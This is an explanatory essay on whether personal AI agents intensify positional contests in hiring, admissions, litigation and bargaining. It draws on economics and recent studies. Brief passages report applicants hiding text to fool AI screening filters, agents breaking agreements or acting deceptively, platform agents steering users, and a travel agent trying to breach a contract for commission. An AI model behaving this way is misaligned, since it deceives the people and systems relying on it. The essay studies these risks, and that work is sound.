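# Will personal AI agents intensify zero-sum positional competition?

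## Positional competition and what personal AI agents change

Positional competition is competition for things that do not become more plentiful when more people want them, such as a particular job, a place at a selective university or the top line of a search result. Economists have written about it since the 1970s, mostly in relation to houses, schools and careers. A personal AI agent is an AI system that searches, writes, applies, negotiates or bids for one user, and in a contest its purpose is to get that user ahead of everyone else. Once most contestants have one, people could spend more to win the same prizes, spend less, or spend about as much as before while different people win.

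When 200 people apply for one job without AI agents, each spends an evening reading about the firm, rearranging a CV and writing a letter. With agents, the software tailors the CV to the advertisement, drafts the letter and submits the application. Each application is probably better than the one its owner would have written, but the average applicant's chance of getting the job is still one in 200. Applicants benefit from getting their evenings back, but the employer now has 200 polished letters that look much alike, and someone whose agent can write a letter in a minute has little reason to apply for only one job.

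### Positional goods

The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it clearly. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs what he meant. Hirsch distinguished the material economy, where technology keeps making things easier to produce, from the positional economy, which covers goods, services and jobs that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that get worse through crowding as more people use them. For example, nobody can make more Old Masters, and a quiet suburb stops being quiet when everyone moves there. Hirsch also included leadership jobs, because leadership is less enjoyable when many people share it. Tyssedal interprets positional goods as scarce goods whose supply, at least for some years, can be increased little or not at all without lowering their quality.

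Hirsch thought that when too many people want such a good, it may become crowded, or its price may rise as in an auction. His account of jobs is closer to the example of the 200 applicants. Employers screen harder, and people study for more years to reach posts that once took fewer. Each step makes sense to the person taking it, but together the steps leave people worse off than if they had been able to coordinate. Hirsch called this competition a zero-sum game, in which one person's gain is another's loss. Tyssedal thinks the label is only roughly right, since a nearly fixed supply can still grow a little. Hirsch's main complaint was that the game is worse than zero-sum, because the players use up time and money in playing it.

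Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, adopted the term in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), a book about the choice between ranking high in a modest group and ranking low in a grand one. He calls a good positional when its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. His paper *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) illustrates this with two choices. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000 square feet than a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000. But most would choose four weeks of holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one, even though it means ranking lower.

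Frank's argument depends on the gap between the two answers. People give up leisure to compete over houses, much as rival states give up domestic consumption to buy weapons. If rank mattered equally in housing and leisure, there would be no arms race, because any rank a person gained in housing would be offset by an equal loss of rank in leisure.

Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what people would really do, but the argument can be made without them. In his 2004 Giblin Lecture, *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank pointed out that in the United States the cost of sending a child to a school of average quality tracks the price of the average house in the area. A family that doesn't care about the size of its house still has to match its neighbours' spending on housing or accept a worse school. Hirsch's definition implies the same thing more directly,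 since people will compete for anything desirable and scarce whether or not they care about status. This matters for agents because most job applicants want the job rather than the satisfaction of beating the other 199 applicants.

The two definitions differ on some goods, such as access to the seashore, which is positional for Hirsch but not for Frank, because people value the sea for itself. Both definitions include the top places in any ranking. It is reasonable to call a good positional if its value to the holder depends on how it ranks against what others have, or if its supply cannot grow with demand. Jobs and university places usually meet both conditions.

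### How one person's gain becomes another's loss

Frank's best-known example, in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008), is a job interview to which some candidates wear expensive custom-tailored suits. The others now make a weaker impression, though nothing about them has changed. Each has a reason to match the suit, and once all have done so, everyone's chances are the same as before but everyone has paid for a suit. A positional externality is the loss that one person's gain in rank imposes on the people overtaken. Frank compares it to pollution, and his preferred remedy is a tax on consumption.

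*Should regulators care that we buy so many things* (2024) uses the example of applicants to an investment bank, who would all be better off if everyone spent less on clothes. Even if they all saw this, they could hardly enforce an agreement to spend less, because each could gain by breaking it.

### When effort carries information

An employer learns little about ability from a suit that anyone with the money can buy. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out which costly efforts do carry information. In his model, employers cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them, so they rely on things like education. Education is a useful guide only if it takes able people less money, time and strain overall than it takes others. Some level of schooling is then worthwhile for able people but not for others. Employers who pay more for that level find that their expectations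 are correct, so they continue to pay more. Such schooling is a costly signal, an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is less costly for people who have that quality.

Economists call the result separating when signals distinguish people from one another, and pooling when everyone looks alike. Spence showed that if a signal takes the same money and effort for everyone, everyone invests in it equally and employers cannot use it to tell applicants apart.

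His numerical example has two groups of workers, one of which produces twice as much as the other and finds schooling half as hard. Any schooling requirement within a certain range separates the groups perfectly, so raising it within that range only makes the abler workers get more schooling. If the groups are equally large, everyone would be better off without signals. The less able would earn the average wage instead of the low one, and the abler would lose less in pay than they would save on schooling.

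Spence also found that a requirement can persist even when employers learn nothing from it. Everybody meets it because anybody who didn't would be taken for a poor worker, and this can happen whether or not some people find it harder to meet than others. Tailored cover letters could become such a requirement if software lets every applicant produce one in a minute. Sending one would no longer make an applicant stand out, but leaving it out would count against them. Applicants would waste little effort, but employers would lose whatever they used to learn from the letters, and the size of that loss depends on how good a guide the letters were to begin with.

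### Three tests of pure waste

A wasteful contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources to change who wins, without adding to what is won. A contest is entirely wasteful only if it meets three conditions. The number of prizes is fixed. Rank alone decides who gets them, and how well a winner suits the prize makes no difference. The effort has no use outside the contest.

Frank's suits come close, although the winner can at least wear the suit to work. Most markets fail somewhere, and hiring can fail all three tests. An employer who meets two excellent candidates sometimes finds the money for both, and a vacancy that would have stood empty may be filled because somebody's agent came across it. An applicant who reads up on a firm before writing to it may find out that she would hate working there, which is worth knowing. (An agent that does the reading for her takes away the chore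 and possibly the discovery as well.)

The largest failure concerns rank, because people differ in what they are good at and everyone is affected by who ends up where. *Reconsidering Spence* (Perri, 2014) examines a version of Spence's model with skilled and unskilled jobs, in which less able workers produce more in the unskilled ones. Without signals, employers put everybody into whichever kind of job gives the higher average output. If able workers are rare, that is the unskilled job, and their ability goes unused. Signals that identify them then add more to output than they cost. When able workers are somewhat more common, signalling still happens but costs more than it adds. When they are very common, nobody signals, which is the better outcome. Whether signalling benefits society therefore depends on the mix of workers. Perri quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who answered the charge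 that signalling is wasteful by saying that it "permits the sorting".

Haggling over a price also doesn't count as waste, but for a different reason. It can make one person richer and another poorer while using up almost nothing. This is a transfer, which changes who holds money or a prize but consumes no resources in itself.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how a stronger agent can benefit its user at another person's expense. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, set up a classified-advertisement market in which Claude agents did all the buying and selling for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Four copies of the market ran side by side, only one of them binding. In two of the copies, each person's agent was randomly assigned either a strong model, Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. One seller's agent sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same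 buyer in different copies, for $38 when it ran on Haiku and $65 when it ran on Opus. The extra $27 came from the buyer, who got the same bicycle. Across items that sold more than once, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12.

Waste and transfer can be hard to separate. Opus users also closed about two more deals each than Haiku users in the mixed markets. Some of those trades may not otherwise have happened, which leaves both sides better off, and others may have replaced trades that a Haiku user would have made. Comparing users within one market cannot show how many were of each kind. Bargaining can also destroy value when it fails. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a game in which people first choose how tough their agents will be and the agents then bargain. Each person does better with an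 agent that is less desperate to agree, but if everyone chooses one, good deals may fall through.

### What personal agents could do by late 2026

By then, ordinary users could buy general-purpose agents. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* described a product that schedules meetings, arranges travel and debugs computer systems. Mithun MK's newspaper article *Your AI agent will run your errands* listed OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark among the agents that read their users' email and shop for them.

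Other tools were built for a single contest, such as competing for jobs. Jobply, a free browser extension, looks for suitable vacancies, fills in the forms in employers' recruitment software, and writes a CV and cover letter for each post. According to Jobply's *Find Better Jobs and Complete Applications Faster*, users can check every answer before it goes out or switch on automatic submission, in which case each extra application takes the applicant almost no effort.

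Agents that negotiate and bid were less established as consumer products, but Project Deal shows that agents could do both. Its agents posted listings, answered one another, made counteroffers and closed 186 deals in the binding market without consulting the people they acted for. In one of the markets, several agents competed for the same lab-grown ruby and raised its price from the seller's agent's asking price of $60 to $65. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, so the pilot is better evidence that agents can negotiate and bid than of how strangers would fare.

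Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to spread first where the stakes are high, there are many possible partners, and people already pay for help. Their examples include job search, dating and college admissions, which are also among the most positional markets. They add that adopting an agent can make sense for each person but still lead to a poor result for all.

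A strong agent is also a positional good itself. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, whose definition Tyssedal discusses, use legal representation as an example of a good whose worth depends on how much of it others have. A good lawyer is worth more when the other side has a bad one, and the same is true of a good agent in a contest.

### Three kinds of harm

Wasted effort is the evenings, fees and computing power that rivals use up to change who wins. Worse selection means that prizes go to people who suit them less well, because the people awarding them can no longer tell applicants apart. Spence distinguished signals from indices, his term for traits an applicant cannot alter, such as age or a criminal record. If letters stop being informative, employers may well rely more on indices. Selection can get worse even while effort falls. Effort can also be wasted without making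 selection worse, as when every applicant buys a suit and the same person gets the job.

The remaining harm is that work shifts onto others. Suppose 40 firms have one vacancy each and 200 people are looking for work. Writing by hand, each person applies to five firms, and a firm receives 25 applications on average. With agents, each person applies to all 40 firms, and every firm receives 200 applications. One in five people gets a job either way. At two minutes per application, a firm's reading time rises from 50 minutes to nearly seven hours, though the applicants have done less work than before. If nobody at the firm has that much time, the result is congestion, meaning the firm receives more applications than it can examine properly.

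Rivals are also worse off. One person who sticks to five handwritten letters while the others use agents faces 199 competitors at each firm instead of about 24. If the firms chose at random, that person's chance of a job would fall from one in five to under 3 percent. Hadfield and Koh raise the open question of whether congestion could cancel out the gains from easier search when agents search on people's behalf.

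## The case that agents will escalate wasteful contests

Two equally good candidates want the same prize, which is worth $100 to each of them. Without AI agents, each has an even chance of winning and can expect $50. Suppose either can buy an agent for $10. If only one does, that candidate wins 80 percent of the time and can expect $70 after paying for the agent, while the other can expect $20. If both buy one, each again has an even chance of winning but can expect only $40 after paying.

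| What you can expect | Your rival has no agent | Your rival has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| You have no agent | $50 | $20 |
| You have an agent | $70 | $40 |

Buying an agent leaves you $20 better off than not buying one, whatever the rival does. So both buy, and both end up $10 worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A lone buyer's extra expected winnings come entirely from the rival, who loses $30 in expected winnings. That loss is the positional externality, and the buyer has no reason to consider it.

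An agent is worth buying if it costs less than the extra chance of winning is worth. Here the extra chance is 30 percentage points, worth $30, so both candidates would buy an agent at any price below $30. At $29, they would spend $58 together, and each would be left with $21 on average. The waste ratio, the share of a prize's value that contestants use up in competing for it, would be 58 percent.

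Upgrades add to the waste. Suppose a new agent costs another $10 and beats the old one 80 percent of the time. Each candidate again gains $20 on average by upgrading, whatever the rival does, but once both have upgraded, each can expect to net only $30. After four such upgrades, each has spent $50 for an even chance at $100, so together they have spent as much as the prize is worth. A fifth upgrade would still look worthwhile, because neither can get back the money already spent.

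*Cognitive Debt* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument. In its model, people are judged against a benchmark that rises as everyone uses more AI. Each person keeps using a lot of it to avoid falling behind, though all would prefer that everyone used less.

### The doom loop in hiring

*CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad* (Royle, 2026) quotes Daniel Chait, chief executive of the recruitment software company Greenhouse, on what he calls an "AI doom loop" in hiring. Job seekers who hear nothing back pay about $20 for a tool that applies to as many vacancies as they like. Recruiters receive more applications than they can read, and the applications look alike because AI wrote so many of them, so employers use AI to filter them. Applicants who still hear nothing apply for even more jobs. Chait said that everyone is solving their own problem but "making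 the whole system worse".

The two candidates in the dilemma lose only what they pay for their agents. In Chait's account employers lose as well, and their response gives applicants a new reason to escalate. *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* (Paoli 2025) reports that in a Greenhouse survey of 1,200 American job seekers, 41 percent admitted to hiding text in their applications to get past AI filters, and more than half of the others were considering it. An employer learns nothing about the applicant from hidden text, and if everyone uses it nobody gains, so it is even closer to pure waste than Frank's suits. Paddy Lambros, who runs the AI career agent company Dex, told Paoli that many applicants came to interviews unsure what the company did.

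Both men sell remedies for the problem they describe. Chait also says there are too many applicants for too few jobs, which would make job seekers send more applications even without AI. The survey shows that some applicants are trying to beat the filters, but it doesn't show how much time or money the loop wastes.

### Research assistants and the rising bar

Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model of academic careers. In economics and related fields, many people who want to enter a leading PhD programme first spend a couple of years as a professor's research assistant. The pay is low, and they do the job mainly to get a strong recommendation letter. In the model, professors decide how much to invest in AI and how many assistants to hire. The assistants decide how hard to work, and each gets a good or bad letter. Admissions committees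 then fill a fixed number of places.

Suppose 400 assistants are competing for 100 places, and the 200 with good letters each have a one-in-two chance. If AI improves everyone's work so much that all 400 get good letters, the chance falls to one in four, which is what the average assistant had before. These numbers are only an illustration, but in Wang's model, too, an equal boost to everyone leads to more good letters and a lower chance of admission with each one. Professors keep using AI because their own assistants would otherwise fall behind. Wang concludes that competition uses up at least part of what AI adds, and that everyone would be better off if professors could commit to not escalating.

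This result is theoretical and follows fairly directly from the assumption that the number of places is fixed. But similar contests escalated long before AI. Wang cites research showing that submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the number of articles they published fell. Acceptance rates dropped from about 15 percent to 6 percent, and the average article became nearly three times as long, largely because journals demanded more revisions. Wang expects AI to raise the bar again, because if anyone can easily produce a 50-page paper with 100 extra checks, journals will come to expect one. Some of that work is useful, since checks catch mistakes and other people can use the assistants' research whoever gets the PhD places.

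AI can also make selection worse. Wang calls it "effort laundering" when a research assistant passes off polished AI work, such as a literature review, as the result of careful thought. Professors who want committees to trust their recommendation letters then have to judge assistants on original ideas. This makes the letters informative again, but Wang thinks it may favour students from elite universities, which are more likely to have trained them to produce such ideas.

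### Why cheaper legal work may not mean cheaper lawsuits

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and briefs, from what clients want, such as a good settlement. AI makes the documents cheaper. But lawsuits are adversarial, so the result often depends on whose lawyers do better. If both sides double their output, neither is closer to winning, and they may reach the same settlement with twice as much paperwork.

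Litigants can also gain by making a case expensive for the other side, because the party facing higher costs tends to settle on worse terms. In discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which the parties hand over relevant documents, one side can demand far more than it needs, and the other can bury the useful pages among thousands of useless ones. Digital records made searching easier but gave lawyers far more to demand and search. The largest American companies reported that the average cost of their major lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.

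Those figures don't show that digitisation caused the increase, and Curl and colleagues say the evidence on discovery is limited. They also think the race may have an upper limit, since courts restrict the length of filings and some legal questions are only so complicated. AI Frontiers' *Hyperlaw* predicts instead that AI will make both contracts and litigation cheaper, and cites research in which AI sped up legal tasks by 12 to 32 percent. Curl and colleagues could accept that finding, because they question whether faster work gives clients cheaper results.

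Some evidence comes from people who go to court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. The share in which people represented themselves had long been about 11 percent but reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. By mid-2025, these cases generated 158 percent more entries in court records during their first 180 days than before AI, and they were not ending any sooner. An AI detector flagged 18 percent of a sample of complaints from early 2026, compared with almost none from before generative AI.

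Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that growing consumer debt may have brought more people to court. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* raises the more hopeful possibility that AI is helping people without lawyers get a hearing. The new cases aren't all waste if they let people contest unfair debts. But judges have to deal with them, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

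### Tougher bargainers

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that people can gain by sending someone with different incentives to bargain for them. Hadfield and Koh build on this when they describe a bargaining game in which tougher agents can make good deals fall through. People can shape a human negotiator's motives only so far, but they may be able to choose an AI agent's aims quite freely. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could lead to a "race to the bottom".

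Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $60. If their agents split the difference, the price is $50 and each side gains $10. If the seller instead tells her agent to refuse anything below $55, the agents split the difference between $55 and $60, so she gains $17.50 and the buyer gains $2.50. But if the buyer has also told his agent to refuse anything above $45, there is no sale, and they lose the $20 they could have shared.

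A candidate whose rival has an agent does better with one too, but a buyer who knows he faces a stubborn agent does better by giving way, because getting $2.50 is better than getting nothing. Deals are most likely to fail when each side instructs its agent without knowing the other's instructions. Hadfield and Koh present the race as a possibility and don't estimate how likely it is. They also describe how agents could avoid such traps. If agents can read each other's code, each can make its cooperation depend on the other's, and theorists have shown that this can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

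### When only some people can afford a good agent

Richer people could gain rank by using better agents or more of them. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, note that people may differ in whether they can use an agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run at once. They think agents could create new kinds of inequality because running many of them is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool, and because agents can bid and negotiate against one another. Providers can charge more for agents that plan better or work more reliably, and individuals may be unable to afford large numbers of them.

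If only one of the two candidates can afford the $10, the result stays at $70 and $20. This wastes $10, compared with $20 in the race. The harm is mainly a transfer of $30 in expected winnings from the poorer candidate to the richer one. If the prize is a job and the poorer candidate would do it better, the employer is also less likely to hire the right person. Giving the poorer candidate an agent makes the contest fair again but uses up another $10, so as long as agents are expensive, reducing inequality increases waste.

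Sharp and colleagues also explain how agents could make competition more equal. If running AI models keeps getting cheaper, a basic agent may be good enough for most tasks, and several modest agents can sometimes outperform one stronger agent. Widely available agents could also do work that once required expensive experts. Wang similarly suggests that AI could act as a private tutor for students from universities with fewer resources. It is less clear how well this would work in a contest for rank, because a cheap agent that writes a good letter may not help much if a more expensive one writes a better letter and the employer can tell the difference.

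### How large is the loss?

The dilemma shows how people can be drawn into wasteful spending, but not how much they will waste, because the agent's price and the 80 percent chance are invented. The result can change with 200 candidates instead of two. Winning 80 percent of the time against one equal rival is like holding four tickets in a draw against the rival's one. With the same advantage over each of 199 rivals, the only candidate with an agent would win about 2 percent of the time instead of 0.5 percent. That improvement is worth about $1.50, so nobody would pay $10 for an agent and nothing would be wasted. But if the agent cost 35 cents, everyone would buy it, and together they would spend $70 competing for $100.

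The dilemma also leaves out the evenings that applicants already spend on applications without agents. If each of the two candidates used to spend $30 worth of time on the application and an agent now does all that work for $10, each one's expected gain rises from $20 to $40, even though neither is more likely to win. The tools that Chait blames for the doom loop cost about $20, and they save ten hours for someone who used to write ten applications by hand at an hour each.

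## The case that agents will save effort and widen the gains

If 200 people each spend three hours applying for one job, they spend 600 hours in total, worth $12,000 at $20 an hour. If agents do the same work for 50 cents a person, the total falls to $100. The firm still hires one applicant, quite possibly the same one, and the other 199 have lost almost nothing. People who expect agents to do more good than harm point to these savings. They also expect agents to find people jobs and homes that suit them better, and some of their arguments suggest that rivals' agents could agree to stop trying to outdo each other.

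Applicants keep the effort they save only if they don't use it to compete harder, and Shahidi and colleagues give a reason why they might not compete harder. People pay a lot to hire someone who can beat another person's hired help, because the best negotiators and lawyers are scarce and high pay brings out extraordinary effort. But anyone can copy software at almost no cost, and a bigger fee doesn't make it work harder. An agent may do better with more computing power, in which case people will buy more of it when more is at stake. Shahidi and colleagues expect those gains to shrink as agents improve, though, until companies offer agents free with advertising, as they do with internet search.

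How soon that happens matters because people will keep upgrading as long as better agents give them a large enough advantage. In the earlier contest for $100, both candidates kept upgrading because each new agent beat the old one 80 percent of the time. If a new agent won only 52 percent of the time, a $10 upgrade would add just $2 to a candidate's expected winnings, and both would keep the old one. In Project Deal, the stronger model got its users better prices, so better agents still gave their users an advantage in December 2025.

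### Transaction costs

In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase argued that people organise so much work inside firms, instead of buying it on the market, because using a market has its own costs. You have to find people to deal with, learn their prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that they keep it. Economists call these transaction costs, and Shahidi and colleagues think agents could do most of this work very cheaply.

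Coase later used the same idea to explain why neighbours fail to settle disputes. Suppose a workshop earns $100 a week from a night shift, and the noise costs its neighbour $150 a week in lost sleep. If the workshop has the right to make noise, the neighbour can pay it $120 a week to stop, and both gain. If the neighbour has the right to quiet, the workshop can't afford to buy it. The noise stops either way, and the rule only decides whether the neighbour has to pay. But paying the workshop to stop leaves the two of them only $50 a week better off in total, so if arranging and enforcing the deal costs $60 a week, they won't make it and the noise will go on.

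Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, thinks agents could cut such costs to almost nothing. In Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), a delivery truck's agent either pays residents a clean-air fee or picks another route, and the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition to set a price for a factory's pollution. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also expects agents to find partners, negotiate and verify cheaply on people's behalf.

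Frank compares positional externalities to pollution, so the idea extends naturally to contests, where rivals who harm each other by getting ahead could pay each other to hold back. Krier writes about neighbours and factories rather than job applicants, but he hopes agents will let people escape "zero-sum traps". A commenter on the essay objected that some transaction costs are useful, because people who bother to overcome them reveal what they want or can do. These are the costly signals Spence described.

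### Wider search and better-known wishes

People compare only a few options because looking takes time, whereas an agent can compare thousands. The better matches that result can leave people better off even when the number of jobs is fixed. A baker and a mechanic who each take the first vacancy they hear of may end up in each other's jobs. If their agents check every vacancy in town, both are more likely to find work they are good at, and neither gains at the other's expense.

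Firms also profit from people's mistakes. Many customers choose phone contracts that don't suit their usage, and websites steer visitors towards whatever earns the site the most. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to resist nudges and advertising that carry no information. A job seeker's agent, for instance, could compare pay and hours and ignore the recruitment video. They base this on economic theory, not measurement, and they expect firms to respond by designing pages that sway agents instead of people.

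An agent also has to know what its user wants. Someone selling a house mainly wants a good price soon, which is easy to explain. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the neighbours and much else, and could hardly rank every house in a city. Agents can learn from ordinary conversation and from patterns in what people choose, such as a buyer repeatedly liking houses with large windows near parks. But when someone cares about many things, small errors in describing those preferences can lead the agent to options far from what the person wants.

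Agents might ask questions that people avoid. A woman who asks an employer about maternity leave may worry about what the question reveals. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking everything the law allows, the employer learns nothing about her from the question, because every applicant's agent asks it.

### Deferred acceptance

If people's wishes were easier to learn, it would be easier to use deferred acceptance, a matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant ranks the places, and each place ranks the applicants. Everyone applies to their first choice. Each place holds the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. If a higher-ranked applicant applies later, the place switches. No acceptance is final until the applications stop.

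Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are applying to three colleges, North, East and West, each with one place.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | East | West |
| Ben | North | West | East |
| Cleo | East | North | West |
| North | Cleo | Ben | Ana |
| East | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| West | Ana | Ben | Cleo |

Ana and Ben both apply to North, which keeps Ben and turns Ana away. Cleo applies to East, which keeps her for now. Ana then applies to East, which prefers her and drops Cleo. Cleo applies to North, which prefers her and drops Ben, and Ben goes to West. The result is stable, meaning no applicant and college would both prefer each other to their final matches. Ana would still prefer North, for example, but North would rather keep Cleo.

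If the colleges made their first acceptances final, North would take Ben and East would take Cleo, so Ana, turned away by North, would be left with West. She could have got into East by pretending it was her first choice. Applicants in this system gain by guessing where they stand a chance, so an agent that guesses better than other people's agents is worth paying for. With deferred acceptance, Ana loses nothing by trying North first, because East will still drop Cleo for her. No applicant can get a better place by lying about their ranking, although a college can sometimes gain by lying about its own.

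The procedure needs full rankings, which are tiring for people to produce. Shahidi and colleagues say this is why most matching platforms, such as Upwork and Tinder, use simpler recommendations that show many people the same "best" options. They think agents could use a few paragraphs from each job seeker and employer to rank thousands of alternatives for them.

That would remove the guesswork about where to apply, but applicants would still compete to impress. If North ranked Cleo first because of her essay, Ana would still gain from an agent that wrote a better one.

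### Whose side the agent is on

Most of these gains depend on the agent working for its user. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) predicts that, by default, companies that run search, shopping and social media, or hope to, will build "platform agents" that serve the company instead. Such an agent could favour the company's own products or those of paying partners, and it would know its users well enough to steer them. A job platform paid by employers would have a similar reason to steer applicants.

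Kapoor and colleagues want people to have "agent advocates", which would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud and act only for the user. They call for public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, common standards that let agents work across sites, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

Krier is less worried, because he assumes that switching agents will involve almost no difficulty and expects users to drop a disloyal agent as soon as a better one comes along. Kapoor and colleagues expect switching to be hard, because an agent that has learned about someone for years gives much better service than a new one. Letting people transfer what an agent has learned to a competitor would reduce this disagreement.

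Loyalty doesn't settle conflicts between users, though. In the contest for $100, a loyal agent would advise each candidate to spend the extra $10. A platform that served both candidates could in principle tell both to save their money, but it would earn more by selling the upgrade to both.

### Programs that read each other's code

Both candidates in that contest would be better off if neither spent the $10, but a promise not to spend it is unreliable because whoever breaks it gains $20. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how computer programs could make the promise binding, even between strangers who compete only once.

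Each candidate submits a program that can read the other's code before it decides. Both submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical and spends the $10 if it isn't. Both programs therefore hold back, and each candidate can expect $50. A candidate who submits anything else faces a rival who spends, and can expect at most $40. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

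The same method can support lopsided deals. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could get while the others punished them, which here is $40. If one candidate always holds back and the other spends a quarter of the time, the first can expect $42.50 and the second $55. The first still does better than the $40 they could get by breaking the deal.

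An agreement that depends on programs having identical code is easily broken. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in an interview, Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), that one extra space in the code would be enough. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) develops a sturdier version in which each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A theorem in logic guarantees that two such programs will find their proofs, even though the rule sounds circular.

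But proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run each other instead. The simplest kind holds back in, say, 5 percent of cases without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice. If the other program runs the first one in turn, the chain ends after about 20 steps on average, when one of them holds back without running the other, and each program above it in the chain then does the same.

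Each program has to run all the others, so every step starts an average of 1.9 new runs with three players and 189 with 200, and the process may never end. Running just one rival at random doesn't solve the problem in every game, because a program that detects a rival's spending can't determine whether that rival started it or was punishing another player. Cooper and colleagues give every program the same stream of random numbers, which limits how deep the runs can go. This lets the programs sustain nearly everything that identical code can, which they can't do without the shared numbers.

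### How much agents must know about each other

Real agents would rarely see all of a rival's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) paired eight simple programs in a prisoner's dilemma and varied how much each could tell about its opponent. In one test, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 percent sure of facing a program they would cooperate with. None cooperated when the available information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but at 48 percent every simulated population ended up cooperating fully.

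The exact threshold depends on the eight programs, and the test covered only two players at a time. But the sudden jump suggests that agents could reveal a lot about themselves and get no cooperation in return.

Language models can at least read strategies written as code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 such programs and asked whether each program would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time. At that rate, an agent facing 199 rivals would misjudge about 24 of them. Newer models probably do better, but a single misjudgment could end an agreement that collapses when anyone appears to cheat.

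Being able to read the code also didn't guarantee cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the agents that scored best became more common. In a coin-collecting game, agents that maximised their own score displaced both the deceptive agents and those instructed to avoid deception. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over.

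Reading a rival's code also helps only if the rival is running it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), secure hardware can certify that a particular program ran, but the person checking has to know what the program does, and companies may keep their agents' code secret. A cryptographic proof can show that some code is safe without revealing it, but not that the other agent is running it. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes such proofs as practical for small tools but not for the large language model at an agent's core. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of proving which model ran, but estimates about 120 seconds per proof.

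Even a perfect check would cover only the program, so an applicant whose agent has agreed to send one plain letter could still write a better one by hand or use a second agent.

### Contracts that agents cannot break

Agents could also sign contracts, but they may not keep them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language-model agents broke agreements when it suited them, and concludes that real institutional incentives will be needed. Krier also leaves enforcement to the courts when a deal goes wrong.

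Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a way to prevent breaches of contract. The parties write their contract in a formal language, and the agent can act only through a checking program that both parties trust. The program carries out an action only if the agent supplies a proof that the action complies with the contract. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel's rating is 5 and the contract requires at least 7, so the agent can't produce a valid proof and the booking doesn't go through.

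This could work well between a client and a contractor. Ciliberto and colleagues develop it for one agent under one contract. The checker can only stop actions that go through it. A family can put its money and passport in the checker's custody, but rivals for a job can't ensure that all their contact with the employer goes through a checker.

### Thousands of rivals

With many contestants, the main difficulty is that people gain by staying out of the agreement. In the earlier example, 200 applicants compete for a $100 prize, and having a 35-cent agent is like holding four tickets in a draw instead of one. Each applicant can expect 50 cents if nobody buys an agent, and 15 cents after paying for one if everyone does. If 150 people agree not to buy agents and the other 50 buy them, the 150 can expect 29 cents each and the 50 can expect 79 cents each after paying, so everyone would rather be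 one of the 50. The members could threaten to buy agents as soon as one outsider does, but then a single outsider could leave everyone expecting 15 cents.

A successful agreement would also attract more applicants, because people would know they could expect 50 cents instead of 15. Once about 670 people are holding back, each can again expect only 15 cents. Tennenholtz's many-player version avoids this because it starts from a fixed list of players. An employer doesn't have such a list until applications close, and the applicants never see it.

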